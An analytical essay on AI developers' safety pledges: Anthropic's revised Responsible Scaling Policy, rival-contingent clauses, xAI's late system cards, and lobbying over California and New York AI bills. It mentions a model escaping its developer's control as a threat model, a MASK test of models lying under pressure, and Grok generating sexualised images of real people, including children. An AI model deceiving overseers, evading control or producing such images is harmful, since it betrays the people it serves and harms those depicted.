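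Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which then meant one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If only one competitor has adopted a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

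Other duties don't depend on rivals. Anthropic must maintain its existing ASL-3 protections, publish the reports, commission a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures, and let staff report violations anonymously. It must submit a Risk Report to outside review if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Under later amendments, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, can request such reviews and approve the reviewers. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This describes an attitude, so an outsider could never show that Anthropic had broken it.

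It is also unclear how much of this the law can enforce. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations, so breaching the RSP would not automatically breach the framework California requires.

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one of them paused while others carried on, it wrote in version 3, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic (2026), announcing the change, added that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. That made it hard to persuade anyone else to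 act. Politics in Washington had also turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite at Anthropic, gives the fullest defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that the old promise damaged the company's judgement. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required security ready in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. Everyone involved therefore knew that honestly judging a model to be dangerous could do the company enormous harm. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure to make them.

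Karnofsky also expects that if Anthropic paused alone now, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He accepts that a lone pause might be right one day, but he doubts that anyone can define the circumstances well enough in advance to promise one. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model because some companies close behind the leaders would see any pause as an opportunity. But a rival in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma would see it that way too. His post does not settle the more important question of whether those companies would accept a deal that bound everyone.

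If no company can act alone, the obvious remedy is rules for all of them. Williams and Freund broadly accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, but think it is doing less to obtain such rules than its own reasoning calls for. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, goes further and blames the companies for the race itself, arguing that they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

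### Did the promise ever constrain Anthropic?

A harsher criticism is that a promise never constrained a company if the company withdraws it once it becomes expensive to keep. Tegmark told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to proceed when proceeding would be dangerous. He also points out that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made those commitments.

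A release delayed by the policy would be evidence against the critics, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor Karnofsky's long post names one. Even if there was no pause, that wouldn't prove the critics right, because fear of having to pause can make people get the safeguards ready on time. Outsiders might also have missed a pause. In an earlier online exchange, *The security conditions could trigger a pause all on their own*, a commenter who thought the security rules might well force Anthropic to pause didn't know whether it would announce one.

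The best evidence that the policy changed anything is Anthropic's work on ASL-3. In May 2025 the company activated these protections, which include filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, because it could no longer rule out the danger. More than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was real. The filters required work from many departments and annoyed customers when they blocked harmless requests. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very like the RSP. His account is specific and plausible, though he is describing his own project and some other companies have adopted similar filters. He also says that some of the security effort may have gone to the wrong things, and he does not believe any leading company would pause for long because of a policy like this.

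Other evidence favours the critics. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with authorised access to model weights. It said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from users getting around the filters. That may be right, but Karnofsky says some staff had thought the standard covered such insiders, and he considers that goal unrealistic in the time available. If that was also a reason for the change, Anthropic weakened at least part of the requirement when the deadline arrived.

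Anthropic also fell short of its testing rules and then loosened them. Its page of policy updates lists several lapses from the first year (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. More seriously, the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and some left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and disclosed them voluntarily. It then removed the fixed margin from the policy, saying the science was not good enough to support one, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

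The timing of version 3 fits both readings. Two weeks before publishing it, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder. A critic would say Anthropic dropped its promise just before it would have had to keep it. Karnofsky replies that he began pushing for the change in February 2025, and that waiting until the last moment would have sent other companies a worse signal. Anthropic could also have kept the popular promise and relied on footnote 17 when the time came. Instead it lost some trust by giving the promise up openly before it had to, which is modest evidence of good faith.

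On this record, Anthropic was willing to do a good deal of engineering work and upset some customers to keep its promise. Nobody knows whether it would have gone a year without a new model, because it withdrew the promise before having to choose. Internal launch schedules would help answer that question, especially one showing that a finished model had waited for its safeguards. So would the company's behaviour after a future Risk Report that finds a high level of danger.

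### The earlier dispute over the frontier

Many people had taken the promise to be firmer than footnote 17 suggested, and Anthropic's staff had encouraged that belief. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that in almost every conversation he had about the subject, employees told him to hold Anthropic to the RSP. They contrasted it with an older, vaguer promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities, which many of them denied the company had ever made. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger publicly told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

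The argument about the older promise became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and said it outperformed GPT-4 on many standard tests. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had reportedly said that Amodei told him the company was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a launch. If that report is accurate, Amodei called this a commitment, but he did so in a private conversation, and no published document contains the statement.

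Anthropic's published statements were weaker. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said it generally did not publish research on improving capabilities because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities, and gave the delayed release of the first Claude as an example. Yet the company also wrote, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that working with frontier models was "an essential ingredient" in finding ways to reduce the risks of AI. A company can work at the frontier without advancing it only if it accepts never being clearly ahead.

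"We do not wish to" expresses an intention, which people may change when circumstances change without owing anyone an explanation, unless they encouraged others to rely on it. "We will not" expresses a commitment, so the listener has grounds for complaint if the speaker breaks it. Moskovitz's version falls between the two because it used the word "committed" but left "meaningfully" undefined. Claude 3 beat GPT-4 by small margins on many tests, and a defender could say that this was not a meaningful advance. The 2023 RSP was much easier to check because it named thresholds, tests and consequences, but Anthropic could revise both promises.

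### Clauses that depend on rivals

Other companies have also made their promises depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's equivalent of the RSP is its Preparedness Framework, and the April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that such a release has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

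Google DeepMind's version is looser and does not set out conditions like OpenAI's. In the February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole field applies them, and warned that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's footnote 17 required it to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to remain safer than the rival. Anthropic could also act on a forecast, since the clause covered a rival that was about to cross a threshold. That is risky in an industry where companies know little about each other's plans. Two developers could each relax because they expected the other to, without either breaking its own rules.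 OpenAI reportedly rushed out ChatGPT in 2022 because of a similar mistake about Anthropic.

Suppose four companies all have a clause like OpenAI's, and each keeps its safeguards at 10 on some scale. One releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 2. The other three may then lower theirs to 3, because that is still more protective than 2. The clause keeps them from falling below the first company, but the least careful company still determines how low the others may go.

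The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but whether it does depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one poorly guarded model. Once the defector has supplied it, weaker safeguards elsewhere add relatively little risk, and the condition makes some sense. The danger of a model escaping its developer's control is different, because each badly guarded model is a separate hazard. If each of four companies adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster with weak safeguards and 0.2 with strong ones, the total after one defection is about 2.6 points. Each of the other three can argue that weakening its own safeguards adds only 1.8 points to a risk that already exists, but if all three do so, the total rises to about 8.

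By contrast, Anthropic's new clause promises stronger safeguards when rivals have them. It could help companies that would slow down if they trusted each other, but it doesn't apply if even one relevant competitor falls short. If Anthropic had four such competitors, and each independently had a 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four met it would be about 66%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they had, and Karnofsky admits that a company can rarely know this about its competitors. He describes these commitments as a way to signal intentions, and considers both their benefits and their drawbacks "pretty low".

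## Rival labs' criticism of xAI, and the business between them

A promise that depends on rivals' safeguards only works if the rivals publish what those safeguards are, which developers usually do in a system card. xAI published no card when it released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, nor had it published one for any earlier model. The day before the release, an existing version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network. Within about a week, safety researchers at two rival companies complained publicly.

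Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of safety reporting "reckless" and a break from industry practice. Both men posted under their own names and did not claim to speak for their employers. Barak wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, he named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as labs that usually publish cards. He also objected to Grok's new "companion mode", which he thought amplified the worst existing problems with emotional dependence on chatbots.

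The critics' employers stood to gain if xAI looked careless, but that hardly affects the main complaint, because anyone could check whether xAI had published a system card for Grok 4. Marks granted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said that they at least assessed safety beforehand and documented what they found. The claim that xAI had not tested the model was harder to check. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results, so outsiders could not judge the tests.

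xAI published its first model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, along with a Risk Management Framework. The criticism may have hurried it, but the framework was already overdue. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI produced only a draft by then, and later missed its own May deadline for the final version.

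To guard against models that pursue goals of their own, xAI's framework required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. AI Lab Watch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic cases of this problem.

### Late and missing cards at Google and OpenAI

Google and OpenAI had also released models without a card earlier in 2025.

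| Model | Released | Card published | Delay | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days | It tested the system before launch, and the card accompanied a wider release |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days | The first release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | No card | It was not a frontier model |
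| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days | Its adviser said it had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google's defence is weaker than OpenAI's, because Google offered its experimental model to all users of the Gemini app within days of the launch. The April card was also short, and a fuller technical report followed only in June. GPT-4.1 was less capable overall than o3, which OpenAI released two days later with a system card, so the more dangerous model did get a published assessment. But both companies classified their own releases, Google as experimental and OpenAI as behind the frontier, which let them decide when their promises of transparency applied.

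Whether the critics were consistent depends on which standard they meant. If every major release needs a card on the day it appears, Google and OpenAI also failed, OpenAI most relevantly with GPT-4.1, three months before Barak's post. Both companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would report publicly on significant new models, a promise xAI never made. If a developer must document the safety of its most powerful models at or soon after release, xAI was the clear outlier, because it had published no card since its first model in 2023. Marks plainly meant this second standard, and he acknowledged the other companies' faults. Barak's complaint was also fair, though it would have been stronger if he had mentioned GPT-4.1.

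Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which doesn't sell AI models, reached a similar ranking in its AI Safety Index. In summer 2025 it found that no major company was adequately addressing the risks of advanced AI. A year later Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. The institute had little obvious reason to be hard on xAI, since Musk was one of its early donors.

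### Grok's sexualised images

The next dispute was about harm that had already happened. In late December 2025 xAI launched a feature for altering images, and X users soon found that they could use Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of Grok's posts. Musk first responded by laughing at the altered images and praising a rise in X's user numbers, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.

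In early January X's safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This was a disavowal that condemned the images and blamed users. In July xAI went further and sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). People who make such images are responsible for them, but xAI built the tool and could change what it would produce. The company promised tighter limits, yet in June Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women (International Business Times UK, 2026, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*).

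Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). In October Ofcom was still concerned about X, but by then mainly over its handling of illegal hate and terrorist content (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). The European Commission is also investigating, and Vergnolle treats the case as a test of whether the EU can enforce the rules it already has. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

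In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had acquired xAI that February. The states allege that xAI deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users, and Virginia claims that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits". SpaceX responded with a long statement on X about protecting children. No court has ruled on the allegation. If xAI did weaken safeguards to make money, the plan may have been a poor one, since SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses by December 2025, partly because of complaints about sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. SpaceX also warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation.

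### Musk's call for a pause

Musk had himself condemned how other companies developed AI. He was a prominent signatory of *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023. It criticized an "out-of-control race" and called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nevada's business records show that X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March, 13 days before the letter's date, with Musk as its only listed director. The press discovered the company in mid-April, and Musk announced xAI publicly on 12 July.

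That July, Musk explained that he would pause advanced AI development if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build a good AI himself. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would reason the same way. Musk also seems to have stayed within the letter's terms. A six-month pause would have ended on 22 September 2023, and xAI released its first model, Grok-1, that November. The letter would have allowed its training anyway, because Grok-1 was weaker than GPT-4 in xAI's own tests.

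The letter's terms suited a newcomer very well. They would have stopped OpenAI from improving on GPT-4 while leaving xAI free to hire researchers, buy chips and train models up to that level. Musk would have signed whether he was sincere or calculating. He could have shown he was sincere by disclosing the new company when he signed, which would have done him little harm and let readers discount his advice accordingly.

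Musk's public position has changed a lot since then. In *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, remembers Musk as a loud voice on AI as an existential threat and notes that he now predicts a world of abundance. SpaceX claims "one of the fastest iteration cycles in the industry" in its *S-1/A*, an amended version of the prospectus that a company must file before it first sells shares to the public, and discusses which companies are "best positioned to win the AI race". Musk may have changed his mind, but either way the letter is a poor guide to what his company does now.

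### Anthropic rents Musk's data centres

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built to train Grok. The two companies quickly expanded the deal and revised its terms, so the terms given in their filings differ.

| Date and source | Capacity | Price | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May, Anthropic's announcement | Over 220,000 Nvidia chips | Not given | Not given |
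| 20 May, SpaceX's prospectus | Parts of Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus 2 | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, less in the first two months | On 90 days' notice |
| June, SpaceX's amended prospectus | About 325,000 Nvidia chips | The same | On 90 days' notice, after three months |
| 26 October, Anthropic's prospectus | Further capacity, all due by December | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, up to $120.5 billion in total | On 90 days' notice, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

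Willison (2026) quotes the May wording, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) sets out the October terms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) was right about the terms in May, but that total was a maximum, since either company could have ended the arrangement long before Anthropic had paid that much. The $120.5 billion is a maximum for the same reason. Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease and said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

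In the third quarter of 2026, one unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic.

Anthropic badly needed the capacity. Amodei said its revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in early 2026, when it had planned for tenfold growth, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic announced the deal in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* and doubled some limits for paying users of its coding tool the same day. A spokesperson later confirmed the price and said the capacity was for inference, meaning running finished models for customers, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

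SpaceX gained income from chips that Grok did not need, and a famous customer to show investors just before its stock-market listing. In the first quarter of 2026, its AI division had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of almost $2.5 billion. At the June price, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion a quarter, over four times that revenue. By October SpaceX had reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes to its AI business.

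Musk's stated opinion of Anthropic improved around the time his company made a deal with it. In February 2026 he accused Anthropic of stealing training data, called its models "misanthropic and evil" and wrote that the company "hates Western Civilization", according to a chronology in the Miami Herald. In March he asked whether there was a more hypocritical company. On the day of the deal he wrote that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and that "No one set off my evil detector." After that, he said, he was willing to lease Colossus 1 to Anthropic because his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2 (quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). In July he said he had been wrong about Anthropic (eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader*).

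The people he met may have persuaded him. But Anthropic was a competitor when he insulted it and a customer when he praised it, so his commercial interest explains both opinions. He was also suing OpenAI at the time, and the deal strengthened OpenAI's main rival. Outsiders therefore can't learn much about Anthropic from his insults or his praise.

Anthropic had less to retract. Marks had spoken for himself about Grok 4, and the company's announcement of the deal did not mention Grok or xAI's safety record. A company can buy electricity and chips from a supplier without endorsing everything the supplier does. Endorsement would mean vouching for Grok's safety or defending xAI against its regulators, and Anthropic did neither in its announcement. The one standard it set there for its partners was about the location of data centres, not xAI's conduct: it said it was "very intentional" about adding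 capacity in democratic countries.

Still, the payments help xAI, which was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 while Anthropic's money came in. How much they help depends on what SpaceX would otherwise have done with the chips. On 1 June, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers because computing power was scarce. If so, refusing the deal would have done little except hurt Anthropic's own customers. But SpaceX had a reason to make replacing Anthropic sound easy, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic and so did not have to file the contracts. Axios, by contrast, reported that Grok's users had never filled Colossus 1 and that the deal spared SpaceX a multibillion-dollar write-down. SpaceX would probably have found another tenant during such a shortage, though perhaps not one willing to take the whole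 building a month before the listing.

Anthropic could have asked for something in return, such as a system card with every new Grok model. Neither company has announced any such condition. The only condition about conduct that either has mentioned publicly applies to Anthropic. Musk wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, although Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. Musk may not need one, because SpaceX can give notice without a reason from early 2027. Anthropic's replacement capacity may not be ready by then, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

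Anthropic's staff therefore have a new reason to be careful about what they say about Grok, but there is no sign that the company has silenced its critics in general. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, Marks wrote publicly that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, as Fortune (2026) reported. His criticism covered his own employer but did not single out xAI, so it is weak evidence about whether he would still call a careless Grok release reckless.

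## Support for regulation, checked against lobbying

Nearly every leading AI company says it favours some kind of regulation. Saying so commits a company to little until a legislature considers a particular bill, which the company must then support, oppose or keep quiet about. Much of the lobbying happens in letters and meetings that the public never sees, although US law requires companies to report some of it.

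### What US lobbying reports leave out

Companies that lobby the federal government must file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. They estimate their spending and list the issues and bills they worked on, the lobbyists involved, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. The official instructions, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Page Two*, require them to describe the relevant sections of a bill but not to name the individual offices they approached. Companies also don't have to state their position, so those on opposite sides of a bill can file the same entry.

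Meta's lobbyists worked on online child safety in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, alleges in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) that Meta was trying to weaken the main bill on the subject and sought a clause that would have made the industry immune from child-safety lawsuits. Meta's lobbying report could neither confirm nor refute these allegations.

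The act's definition of lobbying also leaves out many ways of influencing officials. According to the text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2021), it exempts testimony to Congress, speeches, articles, public comments on proposed rules, and written answers to officials' requests for specific information. An employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one contact and spending at least 20% of their working time for the company on lobbying over a three-month period. A chief executive who works 600 hours in a quarter could spend 119 of them lobbying senators without being listed as a lobbyist.

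Trade groups make it harder still to trace a position to a company. When a group lobbies, it files as the client in place of its members. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, it must name a member only if that member pays more than $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and actively helps to plan or supervise it. The technology groups TechNet and NetChoice spent $440,000 and $60,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and an outsider cannot tell how much of that came from each company. The act does not cover lobbying of state legislatures or the European Union, where most of the important AI bills have been.

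### What the companies spent

The table gives federal lobbying expenses in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, except Anthropic's, which comes from Axios. The 2026 figures also come from Issue One. Tech Oversight, another campaign group, reproduced the 2026 first-quarter figures.

| Company | 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
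|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | 16.62 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Nvidia | 4.95 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Other tallies differ. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives Google only $2.9 million for the first quarter. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports $5.9 million for Meta in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, whereas Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two organisations evidently count differently,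 so adding POGO's third-quarter figure to the table would mix two methods.

The lobbying filings don't support a claim as broad as that of Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic, which has backed several state safety bills, spent slightly more than OpenAI in 2025 and about 60% more in the first half of 2026. But its spending doesn't show that it was lobbying for safety rules. It spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million a year later, when it was in a dispute with the Pentagon, and its report for that later quarter listed defence procurement and acceptable use policies alongside export controls and energy. Nvidia's spending rose almost eightfold in 2025, to $4.95 million, but it sells chips abroad and lobbied on export controls, so the total is weak evidence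 of its view of safety testing.

To find out what a company wanted from a particular bill, an outsider needs its letters, proposed amendments and endorsements.

### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. None of this counted as lobbying because he was testifying. OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists that November.

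A licensing requirement would have protected OpenAI from new competitors, who would have needed a licence before they could catch up. Altman's proposed threshold partly addresses this objection, because he asked senators to exempt small companies and open-source projects, and OpenAI would have been among the first to need a licence. But he offered a principle rather than a draft bill, so OpenAI did not have to accept any particular duty.

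OpenAI's lobbying in Europe was much more specific. In September 2022, it sent EU officials a seven-page white paper on the AI Act, which the EU was then drafting. TIME obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and published it in June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony. In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that people could mistake for human work.

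The high-risk classification mattered a great deal because high-risk systems need risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. OpenAI's approach would have put more of that burden on a bank that used GPT-3 to assess loan applications, and less on OpenAI. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. TIME concluded that OpenAI's lobbying seemed to have worked, though Google and Microsoft had argued for much the same thing.

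OpenAI has a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy. It told TIME that European policymakers had asked for its views, and that it supported the separate category the Parliament created for the models underlying products like ChatGPT. It could also consistently want licences for much more powerful systems while thinking GPT-3 fairly safe. In July 2025 OpenAI agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act that includes real duties on safety testing and incident reporting. Anthropic and Google also signed, but Meta refused.

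OpenAI's later statements in Washington are harder to reconcile with its licensing proposal. In March 2025, responding to a White House request for ideas, it proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government that would also relieve the companies of state AI laws. Displacing state laws with federal law is called preemption. That May, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman what a heavy-handed system of prior government approval would do to America's position in the AI race, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz's question was leading, but a licence is a form of prior approval. Altman may have changed his mind as competition from China grew. He also had less reason to propose licences, since the new administration was hostile to them.

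### The bills in California and New York

A company that calls for regulation and then opposes a bill can defend itself by saying the bill was bad. Legislators do write bad bills, and a company that builds AI models may be the first to notice. An outsider can test this defence by checking whether the company specified wording it would accept, and whether it supported that wording when a legislature proposed it.

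California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was the first big test of AI developers' stated support for regulation. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, be able to shut those models down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have made it easier for the state to sue them over catastrophic harm. On 21 August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that frontier AI raised national security questions best left to Congress.

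Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill. He agreed that Congress would ideally act, but doubted that it would. OpenAI had endorsed three federal bills that summer, but they dealt with AI research, education and a federal safety institute, and none would have imposed duties on OpenAI like those in SB 1047. Saying that Congress should regulate AI committed the company to much less than endorsing specific rules would have. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote of Altman, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position.

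In July 2024 Anthropic declined to support SB 1047 as written and sent legislators a list of changes. It asked them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to rely mainly on liability after a disaster, with much less enforcement beforehand. In August legislators removed the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred. In a letter to Governor Newsom dated the same day as OpenAI's, Amodei then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

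Anthropic asked for specific changes to the bill, got many of them and then gave the bill lukewarm support. The changes also served its interests, because the bill would have applied to Anthropic and the amendments reduced its legal exposure. A cynic could say Anthropic weakened the bill and then took credit for supporting it. But a company that only wanted to avoid regulation could have joined OpenAI, Google and Meta in opposing the bill, and after the amendments Anthropic no longer had a public excuse to stay neutral.

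The next year's bill, SB 53, dropped most of what the companies had disliked and focused on transparency. On 12 August 2025, while the legislature was still considering the bill, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had recently promised to sign the code and already had such an agreement, so it would have had little or nothing new to do. The request was partly reasonable, since the EU code is demanding and duplicate paperwork does not improve safety. But it would also have let the company choose its regulator and left California unable to enforce those commitments itself.

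Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It noted that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Compliance would therefore cost Anthropic relatively little, while the law would bind competitors that had been less open. But its support also drew political criticism in October, when David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. The final law met only a small part of OpenAI's request, by allowing developers to follow designated federal rules for incident reports. OpenAI nevertheless welcomed the law as a step towards harmonisation with the federal government.

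OpenAI's conduct looked worse after Nathan Calvin said publicly that October that the company had subpoenaed his private messages with legislators. Calvin was a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 53. OpenAI had issued the subpoena as part of its lawsuit with Musk. Kwon replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in that case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. That would explain questions about Encode's funding, but it doesn't explain as well why OpenAI requested messages about a bill.

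In New York, Anthropic was the company that objected. After the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and that its fines, then in the millions of dollars, could hurt smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors answered that it did not apply to small companies. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated lower fines and a closer match with California's law. Both changes benefited the companies, and both companies then praised the result while calling for a federal standard. Their praise is weak evidence of commitment because it came when opposing the law could no longer achieve anything.

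### OpenAI's reversal in Illinois

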